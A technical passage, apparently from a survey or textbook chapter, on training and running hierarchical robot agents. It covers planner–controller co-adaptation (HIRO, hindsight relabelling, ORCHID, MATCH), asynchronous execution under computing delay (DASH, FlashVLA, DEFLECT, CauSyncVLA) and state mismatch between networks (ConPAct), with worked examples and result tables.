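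Klissarov and colleagues describe the same problem for every learned part of a hierarchical agent, including the termination rule, because each part's training depends on how the others behave. The simple remedy is to train the parts one at a time. For example, the controller can first train on randomly chosen subgoals and then stay fixed while the planner learns. However, the controller's skills then depend on the random subgoals instead of the ones the task turns out to need.

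### Relabelling old subgoals in HIRO

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, let both networks learn at once and repair the planner's old entries. In their method, HIRO, the planner issues a subgoal $g_t$ every few steps. The subgoal is a desired change in the robot's state $s_t$, such as "4 cm further right". The controller's reward is higher the closer it gets:

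$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

After each step, the program subtracts the movement already made, so the target stays in the same place.

Before the planner trains on an old entry, HIRO replaces the subgoal with one that would make the current controller take the recorded actions. It scores each candidate $\tilde g$ by

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde g_i) \rVert^2,$$

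where $a_i$ is a recorded action, $\mu(s_i, \tilde g_i)$ is the action the current controller would choose in the same state, and $\tilde g_i$ is the part of the subgoal that remains at that step. The highest score wins.

In an invented example, the planner once set a subgoal of moving the gripper 4 cm to the right in two steps. The early controller moved it only 1 cm per step, so it stopped at 2 cm. The current controller covers half the remaining distance at each step, so it would move the gripper 2 cm and then 1 cm, reaching 3 cm. The stored entry, in which a 4 cm subgoal leads to 2 cm, is therefore out of date.

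The table compares four candidates. The second action is calculated from the recorded position of 1 cm.

| Candidate subgoal | First action now | Second action now | Squared differences from 1 cm | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 cm (original) | 2 cm | 1.5 cm | 1 + 0.25 | −0.625 |
| 3 cm | 1.5 cm | 1 cm | 0.25 + 0 | −0.125 |
| 2.5 cm | 1.25 cm | 0.75 cm | 0.0625 + 0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| 2 cm (distance actually moved) | 1 cm | 0.5 cm | 0 + 0.25 | −0.125 |

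HIRO would store 2.5 cm as the subgoal. With that subgoal, the current controller would move the gripper 1.25 cm and then 0.625 cm, for a total of 1.875 cm. This is close to the recorded 2 cm, so the entry is roughly accurate again. The real method considers ten candidate subgoals: the original, the change that actually occurred, and eight random ones near that change.

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot. Within 10 million steps, the robot learned to reach the end of a maze in 99% of trials, to clear a block out of its path in 92%, and to push a block into a gap and cross over it in 66%. A single network without a planner made almost no progress. An agent that used the old entries unchanged did surprisingly well on the easier tasks, but relabelling them helped considerably on the two tasks with blocks.

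Nachum and colleagues also tried training the controller first and then freezing it. This did worse than HIRO on the maze and block tasks, which need different movements at different stages. It did better at gathering apples, where the same way of walking works everywhere, and they take this as a sign that their repair is imperfect.

Later papers identify two weaknesses. According to *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023), the current controller usually can't reproduce the old actions exactly, so it may never pass through the recorded states, and the error accumulates from step to step. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) argues that a relabelled entry no longer provides direct evidence about the original subgoal. In the example, the planner learns about requesting 2.5 cm but nothing about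 requesting 4 cm, which it may well do again.

### Hindsight and subgoal testing

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler substitution that replaces the planner's subgoal with the state the controller reached. In the gripper example, the entry would change from 4 cm to 2 cm. A perfect controller would have produced the same entry if the planner had asked for 2 cm, so the entry stays valid however much the real controller changes.

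The planner's reward is 0 for the subgoal that brings the agent to the final goal and −1 for every other subgoal, which favours short plans. The program also copies the entries and, in the copies, replaces the final goal with a state the agent reached, so that even a failed attempt provides an example of success.

With these substitutions, the planner trains only on subgoals that the controller reached, so it may mistakenly assign high values to distant subgoals that the controller can't reach. Levy and colleagues therefore test some of the subgoals (30% in their experiments). During a test, the controller acts without its usual random exploration. If it doesn't reach the subgoal within its limit of $H$ steps, the planner receives a penalty of $-H$.

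Without these tests, the planner always learned to set unrealistic subgoals. Penalising every missed subgoal, including those missed during random exploration, also worked worse, probably because the planner then chose subgoals very close by and needed longer plans.

With one planner and one controller, this method did better than HIRO in simulations of balancing a pendulum, reaching with a robot arm and walking to a target. Levy and colleagues suggest that HIRO's planner may have to wait until the controller's behaviour is stable before it can learn much, whereas their planner trains from the start as if the controller were perfect. But *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* criticises the method for requiring a reward that depends only on where the controller ends up. If the robot lost points for bumping a plate on the way, the substituted entry could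 be wrong, since a perfect controller might have avoided the plate.

### ORCHID's training loop

HIRO and the hindsight method start with untrained networks and use positions as subgoals. Many newer agents have planners that generate images and have already learned from recordings. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) presents ORCHID, a method for such agents.

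Their planner is a diffusion model with 200 million weights. From the first camera image and the instruction, it generates eight pictures that lead step by step to the finished task. The controller, with 250 million weights, receives the current image and the next picture and produces a chunk of eight actions. If the task isn't complete after the last picture, the planner makes a new plan.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is unstable here because the gradient would have to pass through the many random steps the planner takes to generate its images. ORCHID avoids this by adapting a technique from language models, which can improve by training on their own successful answers.

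1. Both networks train separately on the current set of successful recordings. At first, these are human demonstrations.
2. The networks attempt tasks together. Each combination of starting scene and instruction gets up to five attempts, and the program keeps the first success. It discards the failures.
3. The program adds the successes to the recordings, and both networks train again from scratch on the larger set.

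The planner now learns to generate pictures of states that the controller has passed through. The controller learns from movements that led to success while it was following this planner's pictures. No gradient passes between the networks, so there is no need to block one.

Grislain and colleagues tested ORCHID mainly on CALVIN, a simulated table with a drawer, a slider, lights and three blocks. The first training set had 150 demonstrations for each of 34 tasks. In the main test, the agent receives five instructions in a row, and the score is the average number of tasks it completes before its first failure. The results table also includes a version that uses less compute by fine-tuning the existing networks on only the newest successes.

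| Round | Average tasks completed | All five completed | Average tasks, cheaper version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human demonstrations only | 2.69 | 29.2% | 2.69 |
| 1 | 3.64 | 54.0% | 3.52 |
| 2 | 4.05 | 64.1% | 3.76 |
| 3 | 4.28 | 71.3% | 3.80 |
| 4 | 4.42 | 74.5% | Not tested |

With longer training in the fourth round, ORCHID's average reached 4.52. FLOWER, a VLA with 950 million weights that was pretrained on far more data, averaged 4.35. However, ORCHID had collected about 20,000 successful attempts by practising in the simulator, which FLOWER did not do.

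The starting scenes had a large effect. Grislain and colleagues began two thirds of the kept attempts from scenes where an earlier recording had ended, so the drawer might already be open or a block out of place. When the cheaper version started only from standard scenes, its average fell to 2.50 after one round of practice. It got better at the first of the five consecutive tasks but much worse at completing all five.

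### Reachability error

To measure how well the networks fit each other, Grislain and colleagues introduced the reachability error, which is the average distance between the pictures the planner generates and what the camera shows when the controller has tried to match them:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} d\big(O(s_{x_i}),\, \hat o_i\big)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of pictures in a plan, $\hat o_i$ is the $i$-th picture, and $O(s_{x_i})$ is the camera image of the state the controller reached for it. $d$ is the distance between two images, and the outer average covers many tasks, plans and attempts. A plan of two pictures with distances of 10 and 14 would have an error of 12.

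Raw pixel distance can be misleading because a small camera shift changes nearly every pixel. Grislain and colleagues therefore also compared the images using the internal features of two existing image models. All the measures fell from round to round as the agent completed more tasks.

### The pairing test

The rise from 2.69 to 4.28 has several possible causes. The networks may fit each other better, but they also trained on more data and for longer. The planner improved in other ways too. Early on, some of its pictures showed the robot doing the wrong task, or blocks that vanished or changed colour. After three rounds, the new planner avoided these mistakes in the examples that Grislain and colleagues examined.

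To isolate the effect of fitting the planner and controller to each other, they trained a second planner and a second controller only on successes from the first round, using the same number of recordings as the original human set. They then tested all four pairings of original and adapted networks. The errors in the table are based on pixel distances.

| Planner | Controller | Average tasks completed | Error, all pictures | Error, last picture |
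| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | 2.69 | 12.30 | 16.73 |
| Adapted | Original | 2.45 | 11.42 | 14.58 |
| Original | Adapted | 2.86 | 12.76 | 15.60 |
| Adapted | Adapted | 2.89 | 12.56 | 12.80 |

Adapting only the planner made its subgoal images easier to reach, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Grislain and colleagues attribute this to details the images leave out, such as how the gripper should approach and hold the block. The original controller had learned which movements work with the kind of subgoals found in human demonstrations. With the adapted planner's images, it could match the subgoal more closely and still approach or grasp the object in a way that made the task fail.

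Adapting the planner helped only when the controller was adapted too. It lowered the average by 0.24 with the original controller and raised it by 0.03 with the adapted one. Adapting the controller raised the average by 0.17 with the original planner and by 0.44 with the adapted one. Most of the benefit therefore came from the controller.

The reachability error also predicts success poorly. The best pair had a slightly higher error over all pictures than the original pair, but a much lower error on the last picture. The last picture shows the finished task, so it probably matters more than the earlier ones.

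The adapted controller's advantage was specific to its own planner's subgoals. Grislain and colleagues tested this by replacing the planner's pictures with frames from human demonstrations of the same tasks. With these expert subgoals, the original controller completed 90.0% of single tasks and the adapted one 87.6%. The adapted controller had learned from movements made under its own planner's guidance, whereas the expert frames show how a person does the task.

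With equal data, adapting both networks raised the average by only 0.20. A full first round, which kept the human demonstrations and trained for longer, raised it by 0.95. Better fit is therefore part of ORCHID's improvement, but probably not the largest part. A builder can use the same kind of pairing test to find out which network is causing an agent to fail.

### Joint reinforcement learning in MATCH

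ORCHID trains only on successes, so its planner gets no direct measure of how far the controller fell short. *MATCH* (Ye, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes this measure in the planner's reward. Its agent follows written directions through simulated buildings and succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal.

The planner builds a map as the agent moves and chooses a point on the map's edge to visit next. It can shift this point by up to a metre, for instance to the middle of a doorway. The controller receives only the point's distance and direction, a forward depth view and its own previous decision. It turns and moves forward in steps of 25 cm, making at most 16 decisions.

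The planner also receives information about the controller. Before a move, the planner gets the controller's estimates of how well it would do at 16 positions around each candidate point. After the move, the map stores whether the controller reached the target, how often it collided and how far from the target it stopped.

The planner's reward for one subgoal is

$$r_t = \frac{\Delta_t - \mathrm{res}_t}{L},$$

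where $\Delta_t$ is the length of the correct route newly covered, $\mathrm{res}_t$ is the distance still left to the target when the controller stopped, and $L$ is the length of the whole route. A further reward at the end depends on success and on how closely the agent followed the directions.

Suppose a subgoal on a 10-metre route leads the agent 3 metres along it, but the controller stops 1 metre short of the target. The planner's reward is (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2. Reaching an easy target half a metre ahead earns only 0.05, and a harder target that gains 1 metre of route but is missed by 2 metres earns −0.1. The controller has a separate reward for approaching its target quickly, much as in the feudal scheme.

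Training has three stages, because an untrained controller would reach none of the targets and an untrained planner would send it to arbitrary places.

1. The networks train separately. The planner learns from existing route data. The controller first imitates a program that finds the shortest path, and then improves by reinforcement learning.
2. The controller stays fixed and carries out the planner's choices, while the planner learns to imitate correct ones. The planner thereby gets used to the places where a real controller ends up.
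3. Both networks learn by reinforcement learning from the same attempts. The program collects 128 attempts, updates both networks once and discards the attempts.

Discarding the attempts avoids the out-of-date entries that HIRO has to repair, but it requires far more attempts. The third stage repeated its cycle 4,000 times, for a total of 512,000 attempts.

MATCH, which has only 0.5 billion weights, succeeded on 69.0% of routes in R2R-CE, a benchmark with English directions, and on 67.7% in RxR-CE, which has longer routes and several languages. The best earlier system of the same type, which had a fixed hand-written controller, scored 68.1% and 62.3%, so the gain was small on the shorter R2R-CE routes. DualVLN, which has 7 billion weights and a planner that receives no feedback from its controller, scored 64.3% and 61.4%.

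Ye and colleagues changed one part at a time and tested each version on RxR-CE.

| Version | Success | Hours for the third stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full MATCH | 67.7% | 120 |
| Third stage left out | 61.8% | None |
| Hand-written controller | 64.3% | 50 |
| Learned controller, fixed in the third stage | 65.6% | 110 |
| Networks updated in turn | 67.0% | 200 |
| Planner without the controller's estimates | 66.1% | 120 |
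| Planner without the record of earlier moves | 65.5% | 120 |
| No penalty for missed targets | 65.5% | 120 |
| No credit for progress along the route | 62.2% | 120 |

The third stage added 5.9 points. Training the planner alone added 3.8, and training the controller as well added the other 2.1. Updating the networks in turn gave nearly the same result but took much longer, because the attempts collected for one network didn't train the other.

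Without the reward for progress, almost all of the benefit disappeared. The planner chose targets so easy that the controller always reached them, and the agent advanced too slowly to finish. The reward must therefore include progress on the task, because an agent can be useless even when its networks fit each other almost perfectly.

Ye and colleagues also tested MATCH on a small wheeled robot, but in only four indoor attempts, too few to estimate a success rate.

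In MATCH, adapting the planner helped more than adapting the controller, the opposite of the result in ORCHID's pairing test. This may be because driving to a nearby point leaves the controller less to learn than grasping a block does. *InfCoiL* (2026), which trains a simulated human figure to handle objects, fits this explanation. Fine-tuning its controller raised success by 17.28 points to 73.37%, while fine-tuning only the planner helped much less, because the fixed controller could carry out few of the movements the planner tried.

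Further training of the controller alone lowered success to 71.99%. Updating both networks alternately gave the best result, so the extra benefit didn't come simply from more controller training. As in ORCHID, the version whose body followed the planned movements most accurately did not complete the most tasks.

### The costs of a close fit

Networks that have adapted to each other may work worse with other networks. After replacing the planner with a better VLM, the builder should therefore test the new pair and may have to repeat the joint training.

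Keeping the original demonstrations in the training set seems to limit the damage. After three rounds, ORCHID's controller, which had trained on both human demonstrations and its own successes, completed 91.2% of single tasks with expert subgoals, slightly more than the original controller's 90.0%. With its own planner and no replanning, it completed 92.1%.

Keeping everything makes each round take longer. ORCHID's first training took roughly 16 hours on eight H100 graphics processors, and every round after it grows by half the original number of updates, so the fourth takes about three times as long as the first training. The faster version needs only 10% to 20% of the original updates per round, but it stopped improving on CALVIN at about 3.8 tasks.

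The loop also needs some successful attempts to start from. Five attempts include at least one success about 67% of the time if each succeeds with probability 0.2, but only 5% of the time if the probability is 0.01. Grislain and colleagues started with a weaker agent on a simpler set of block tasks, training it on ten demonstrations per task. Over ten rounds, its average success rate rose from 15.6% to 72.6%, about where the agent trained on 100 demonstrations per task had started. Success at stacking blocks began near zero and never improved, because there were no successful attempts to train on.

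One suggestion in such cases is to start with easier tasks. More attempts per scene would also help, but they would take more computing time or add wear to a real robot. A real robot also needs a success detector, because it has no simulator to report the outcome. Any failure the detector mistakes for a success becomes a training example for both networks.

When the agent can't yet succeed on its own, training on recordings can partly fit the planner and controller to each other. Wang and colleagues first trained their Minecraft agent's controller with goal vectors from a general VLM. They then switched to vectors from the agent's own planner and continued training on recorded human play, updating all the controller's weights and a small set of weights added to the planner. The controller adapts to the planner's output without the agent having to complete any tasks, but the planner receives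 no information about which goals the controller can achieve.

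## Running networks at different speeds

A large VLM used as a planner takes much longer to run than a small controller. In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) timed both on the same graphics processor. A VLM with 8 billion weights took 193 milliseconds to process its input. The controller took 35 milliseconds, plus 15 to prepare the image. If the controller waits for the VLM before every decision, each decision takes 243 milliseconds, so the agent makes 4.1 decisions a second.

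At 4.1 decisions a second, a gripper moving at half a metre per second travels about 12 cm between decisions, which is enough to carry it past a banana before the agent can correct the movement. At 20 decisions a second, it travels 2.5 cm.

If all the networks share a clock, the builder has to choose between a small VLM and slow control of the hand. Alternatively, the networks can run asynchronously, each at its own rate, with the controller using the latest message from the VLM.

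### Two kinds of delay

Staleness is the age of the information a network acts on. An asynchronous agent has two such ages. The observation age is the time between a camera image and the action the controller bases on it. The message age is the time between the image the planner used and when the controller uses the resulting message.

In DASH, a new action chunk is based on an image about 50 milliseconds old. The message from the largest VLM is 193 milliseconds old when it arrives and almost 390 milliseconds old by the time the next one replaces it.

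Action chunks add to the observation age, because the last action in a chunk runs later than the first. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, give the average age in control steps as

$$\bar{s} = \frac{H-1}{2} + L,$$

where $H$ is the number of actions the robot executes from each chunk and $L$ is the computing time. With five actions per chunk, 20 steps a second and 100 milliseconds of computing, the average is 2 + 2 = 4 steps, or 200 milliseconds. A plate moving at 10 cm per second travels 2 cm in that time.

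How much a message's age matters depends on its content. "Put the banana on the yellow plate" stays correct until the banana is on the plate, while a rectangle marking the banana's position is wrong as soon as somebody moves the banana.

### Hesitation, jerks and missed objects

Wen and colleagues added delays of up to 250 milliseconds to a simulated robot arm that handled moving objects. When the arm waited for each new chunk of actions, it stopped and started. In one task with π0.5 controlling the arm, the pauses at a 200-millisecond delay cut the arm's average approach speed by 34%, and it fell behind the moving basket it was supposed to reach.

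Old images cause a different fault, in which the arm reaches for where the object had been. One task was to set a bowl on a plate moving at 10 cm per second, which requires landing within a zone 3 cm wide. A delay of 100 milliseconds lowered the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5%. The success rate for grasping a bowl from a moving cabinet fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the objects barely moved, even a delay of 200 milliseconds changed the results by only a few percentage points.

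The pauses disappear if the robot continues its old chunk while the network computes the next one. Wen and colleagues found that with this change, π0.5 succeeded almost as often as it did with no delay at dropping a package into a moving basket and opening a moving drawer. Its success rate did not reliably recover for setting down or grasping the bowl at a 200-millisecond delay, because its actions were still based on old images.

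Asynchronous execution can also make the arm jerk when it switches to a new chunk of actions. The new chunk is computed from a different image, so it may continue the movement in another direction, or the program may start the chunk at the wrong point.

### How DASH separates the clocks

DASH runs a humanoid robot with three separate programs. One handles the cameras and motors, one runs the VLM and one runs the controller. The first program continuously sends images and joint positions. When either of the others is ready for input, it takes the newest message and discards the older ones, so no program waits for another.

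The VLM is frozen (a disputed choice) and sends its internal activations to the controller. The controller also processes the current camera image with its own image network, so it combines the VLM's older interpretation of the scene and instruction with an up-to-date view.

Ordinary training takes all the controller's inputs from the same moment, so it would never include this combination. Wang and colleagues deliberately train the controller on inputs from different moments.

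1. The program picks a moment $t$ in a recording and gives the controller the image and joint positions from that moment.
2. It draws a delay $\Delta$ at random, from zero up to the largest difference measured on the running system, and gives the VLM the image from $t - \Delta$.
3. The controller learns to produce the recorded actions that start at $t$.

The controller never receives $\Delta$ as an input. It has to learn from the examples how far to rely on each source.

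Successive chunks overlap, so the program averages their predictions for the same moment. To line them up, it has to allow for the varying time between their arrivals. If a chunk arrives 0.6 steps after the last one and the program rounds this up to a whole step, it skips ahead a little each time, and the robot moves faster than in the demonstrations. DASH measures the interval and interpolates between neighbouring actions instead.

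Wang and colleagues tested DASH on 50 simulated tasks, with the simulator modified so that the world keeps moving while the networks compute. The middle success column shows the results for DASH's separate programs with ordinary, aligned training.

| VLM weights | Decisions per second, waiting for the VLM | Decisions per second, DASH | Success, waiting | Success, separate programs only | Success, DASH |
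| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 billion | 9.7 | 20 | 64.5% | 61.8% | 65.5% |
| 2 billion | 7.6 | 20 | 66.4% | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| 4 billion | 5.5 | 20 | 63.6% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 4.1 | 20 | 62.7% | 62.7% | 65.9% |

Separating the programs kept the control rate steady, but success rates rose only when the misaligned training was added. The gains are modest, and with about 250 attempts per version, each success rate has a standard error of around three points, although DASH had the higher rate at all four VLM sizes. The largest VLM did hardly better than the smallest, so these tasks showed little benefit from the larger models that DASH makes practical.

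Giving the controller its own view of the scene raised success more than training the VLM did. With the 4-billion-parameter VLM frozen and no image network in the controller, success was 55.0%. Training the whole VLM raised it to 62.6%, while keeping the VLM frozen and giving the controller fresh images raised it to 69.5%.

On the real humanoid, DASH succeeded in 23 of 24 pick-and-place trials and the waiting version in 16. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the waiting version also aligned its chunks with a fixed interval, and Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to this alignment, so the trials don't isolate the benefit of separate clocks. They also didn't test fast reactions, because the objects stood still.

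### Random and fixed delays in training

When Figure trains the planner and controller of its humanoid model Helix end to end, it also offsets their inputs in time, but by a fixed amount that matches the measured difference between the two networks' computing times. On the robot, each network runs on its own graphics processor. The planner updates its vector 7 to 9 times a second and the controller acts 200 times a second, so the controller uses each vector for 22 to 29 decisions as the vector ages. Unlike DASH's random delay, which covers every age the vector reaches, this fixed offset matches only one.

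Neither company compared the two methods. The closest evidence comes from *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (Dey, Van Gool and Paudel, 2026), which reports results for the same agent trained with different ranges of delay. The agent's controller also has its own camera images, but unlike DASH's, it receives the message's age as an input. The table shows success on LIBERO as the VLM's updates become less frequent.

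| Delay in training | No delay | 5 updates a second | 2.5 a second | 1 a second | 1 every two seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.8% | 63.0% | 23.5% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| 1 to 8 steps | 79.5% | 81.5% | 56.8% | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| 1 to 40 steps | 85.2% | 83.2% | 84.8% | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| 1 to 80 steps | 81.0% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 86.5% |

The controller trained without delay still performed poorly when messages were delayed, even though it received fresh images. Training with a narrow range of delays helped only when the messages were fairly recent. Training with the widest range barely reduced performance when there was no delay. A builder should therefore draw training delays from a range that extends past the longest delay expected on the robot.

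Dey and colleagues also moved the target object by 5 cm just before the gripper reached it. Their agent still succeeded in 51.5% of trials, compared with 9.5% for a π0-style model of similar size whose controller depends on the VLM for its view of the scene.

### Repairs for old observations

The most direct fix is to compute actions faster. Li, Tang and Liu (2026) found in *FlashVLA* that π0.5 spends 75% of its computing time turning random numbers into an action chunk, which takes ten passes through the action network. FlashVLA keeps several chunks in a queue, each at a different stage of this process. One pass moves every chunk forward a stage, so after a short start-up each pass delivers one finished chunk. The network can also use the earlier chunks when computing later ones, which helps the movement continue smoothly.

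On LIBERO, FlashVLA averaged 22.1 milliseconds per action when it started the next computation one step early, compared with 53.8 milliseconds for π0.5 waiting for each chunk, a 2.43-fold speedup. Its success rate was slightly higher, at 97.8% compared with 96.9%, and stayed above 97% with delays of up to four steps. VLASH, an earlier method that gives the network the robot's expected future position along with the old image, fell to 93.1% with a four-step delay.

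On a real arm, Li and colleagues scored each of 45 trials for full or partial success. FlashVLA earned 84.4% of the possible points. π0.5 earned 80.0% when it waited and 75.6% when it ran asynchronously without repair. None of these tests used objects that moved by themselves. Such objects may be harder for FlashVLA, because a chunk goes through its early stages while the network receives older images, and only the last stage uses the newest one.

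DEFLECT leaves the computing time as it is and trains the network to allow for it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DEFLECT*, use the fact that a recording contains the images that came later. A frozen copy of the network produces two action chunks, one from the image at a given moment and one from an image up to four steps later. The network in training receives only the input it would have on the robot, but learns to favour the chunk from the later image. The loss for this preference is

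$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_{\text{old}} - \Delta_{\text{new}}]\big).$$

Each $\Delta$ is the network's error on one chunk minus the frozen copy's error on the same chunk. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the network moves towards the newer chunk and away from the older one. The network also continues to learn by ordinary imitation of the demonstrations.

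The table shows success on LIBERO for GR00T N1.7, an open VLA from NVIDIA.

| Training | 1 step of delay | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 92.25% | 84.90% | 69.25% | 50.40% |
| More ordinary training | 91.65% | 85.40% | 75.55% | 62.25% |
| Imitating the newer chunk | 95.20% | 90.10% | 80.60% | 65.75% |
| DEFLECT | 93.60% | 91.05% | 85.30% | 73.10% |

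DEFLECT gained 22.7 points at four steps, but further ordinary training alone gained almost 12. The gain was only 1.4 points for a π0.5 model already trained with VLASH.

Real moving objects gave clearer results. In one task, a robot put a cup on a conveyor belt with one arm and retrieved it with the other. π0.5 succeeded in 76.7% of 30 trials without a repair, 86.7% with VLASH and 96.7% with DEFLECT. In a whack-a-mole game, it hit an average of 8.9, 10.4 and 13.6 targets in 30 seconds, respectively. In Zhu and colleagues' illustration of the cup task, the unrepaired network reaches for the cup's old position, while the network with DEFLECT reaches ahead. This works for motion that resembles the recordings, but the network cannot account for somebody stopping the belt after the camera takes its picture.

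### Repairs for old messages

*CauSyncVLA* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates the planner's message without running the planner again. The message consists of the keys and values that a frozen VLM computes from an image. A small network receives these old features and a record of how the robot has moved since then, and predicts the features the VLM would compute from a new image. Training compares the predicted features with the real ones, and also compares the actions that the frozen controller produces from each.

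Without the comparison of actions, the predicted features were closer to the real ones, but the success rate on LIBERO's ten long tasks fell from 92.8% to 85.6%. Only a few of the errors in the features affect the movement much.

The complete system reached 93.8% on these tasks, compared with 91.2% for π0.5 when it waited for each image. In a separate comparison, removing the predictor cut the success rate from 93.4% to 80.2%. On a real arm that stacked cups and sorted food, CauSyncVLA succeeded in 87.0% of trials and π0.5 in 72.5%. The median response time fell from 72 to 13 milliseconds, and the hand accelerated less sharply. The motion is smoother partly because the system reuses the unfinished end of the last chunk as the starting point for the next.

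The predictor's record contains only the robot's own movements, so if a person moves the banana, the predicted features still place it in its old position until the VLM processes another image. Pan and colleagues also found that reusing the last chunk hurts performance when the camera angle or layout changes.

In navigation, a message between networks can be several seconds old. *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that travels on pavements. A fast network proposes many short paths and scores each one, at least five times a second. A VLM in the cloud receives a camera image with the best paths drawn on it and takes one to three seconds to choose one. By then the robot has moved and the fast network has proposed new paths.

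The program doesn't follow the old path. It shifts it to allow for the robot's movement, compares what remains of it with each new path, and adjusts the fast network's scores:

$$S_i = S_i^{\text{fast}} + w\, e^{-\Delta t/\tau}\, \mathrm{sim}_i$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}_i$ increases as path $i$ gets closer to the VLM's choice, $w$ sets the VLM's influence, $\Delta t$ is the age of the choice, and $\tau$ is usually three to five seconds. With $\tau = 4$ seconds, a choice keeps 61% of its influence after two seconds and 29% after five.

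In simulation, this method succeeded in more than 80% of runs even with a five-second delay. Following the old path directly almost never worked once the delay reached four seconds. However, the simulated VLM always chose the best path, which a real VLM doesn't always do.

On the real robot, Peng and colleagues used a variant that mixes probabilities instead of adding scores, which limits how far the VLM can override the fast network. With this variant, a person had to take over 0.87 times per 100 metres, compared with 3.49 times for the fast network alone and 8.15 times when the robot followed the VLM's old path. The VLM's old output therefore helped when it only guided a choice among current paths, but following it directly was worse than not using it. The method can't help if every proposed path is bad, and on easy stretches the VLM chose worse paths than the fast network did.

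### Why offline accuracy hides delay

An offline test gives the network recorded images and measures how closely its actions match the person's. Each image is paired with the action for that moment, so taking a second rather than a hundredth of a second to respond doesn't change the network's score. Many simulators also don't penalize slow responses, because they pause the simulated world while the network computes.

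*LIBERO-Dynamic* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made the objects in LIBERO's 40 tasks move and kept the simulation running while the policies computed their actions. Six policies that had scored between 94.2% and 98.5% with still objects scored between 27.3% and 57.8% with moving ones. Delay explains only part of the drop, because none of the policies had trained on moving objects, but the original scores revealed neither problem.

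### What to measure before deployment

Computing time depends on the hardware, so the builder has to measure it on the robot's own processor. Zhu and colleagues timed π0.5 at 57, 79 and 152 milliseconds on three graphics processors. At 30 actions a second, those times are delays of two, three and five steps. The slowest responses matter as well as the average because they determine the range of delays to use in training. If every image and message carries the timestamp of the original camera image, the program can also log the observation age and message age for each action.

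The log should show how often the robot runs out of actions while it waits. In one test by Ren and colleagues, π0.5 took 147 milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions. When the robot used at most four actions from each chunk, it had none left in about a third of all steps and succeeded in 23.9% of trials. Success was highest, at 48.4%, with a limit of six actions, the lowest limit at which the robot never ran out. With a limit of 16, success fell to 39.3% because the later actions were based on older images.

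Finally, the builder should test the agent with objects moving at several speeds and with extra delay added. Wen and colleagues found that a delay has roughly the same effect as making the object move faster by a factor of

$$\lambda = 1 + a\,\frac{\bar{s} - \bar{s}_0}{\bar{s}_0} + b\,\frac{I}{H}.$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average observation age, $\bar{s}_0$ is its value without computing delay, and $I$ is the number of steps the robot pauses per chunk. Wen and colleagues fitted the constants $a$ and $b$ separately for each policy and task, using success rates measured over 200 trials each at several object speeds and delays, with and without pauses. For π0.5 setting a bowl on a moving plate, $a$ is 0.33 and $b$ is 0.32.

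If the robot waits 200 milliseconds, or four steps, for each chunk of five actions, the average age rises from two steps to six, so $\lambda = 1 + 0.33 \times 2 + 0.32 \times 0.8 \approx 1.9$. A plate moving at 5 cm per second is then about as hard to hit as one moving at nearly 10 cm per second without delay, a condition in which π0.5 succeeded 71.5% of the time. Across the four tasks, such predictions for π0.5 were typically off by 5.7 percentage points. They were less accurate for GR00T N1.7, whose success depended heavily on where the object started.

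## When the networks read the scene differently

When a delay leaves one network working from an older image than another, the two have different information about the scene. They can also interpret the same image differently.

*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A planner and a controller, both general models that take images, played it together. At one point the plan suited the real board, and the correct moves were right and then up. But the controller misread the upper box as being one column further right than it was. It pushed right twice, which would have made sense if the box had been there, but led to a dead end.

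The control loop that Hu and colleagues describe would not catch this error, so Li and colleagues add a step that compares the planner's reading of the scene with the controller's. They call a contradiction between the two a state mismatch and resolve it with a method called ConPAct.

### How ConPAct counts contradictions

Both networks fill in the same short form along with their usual output. The Sokoban form has four fields: the number of boxes, the number of targets, how many boxes are already on targets, and what is on the four squares around the player. The form for MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys and doors, has fields for the number of visible keys, the numbers of locked, closed and open doors, and what is directly ahead.

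The two forms describe the same image, and neither network receives the other's form before completing its own. A program then compares them. If $v^P_f$ is the planner's value for field $f$ and $v^C_f$ is the controller's, the result is

$$d = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v^P_f \neq v^C_f \text{ for at least one field } f \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The mismatch rate is the average of $d$ over all comparisons in which both forms are valid. In one recorded game, the planner's form had a box above the player and clear floor to the right, while the controller's had floor above and a wall to the right, which counts as one mismatch.

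The program doesn't need the correct answer to find a contradiction. It also gives every contradiction the same weight, whether it is a miscounted door on the far side of the board or a misread square in front of the player.

### How common state mismatch is

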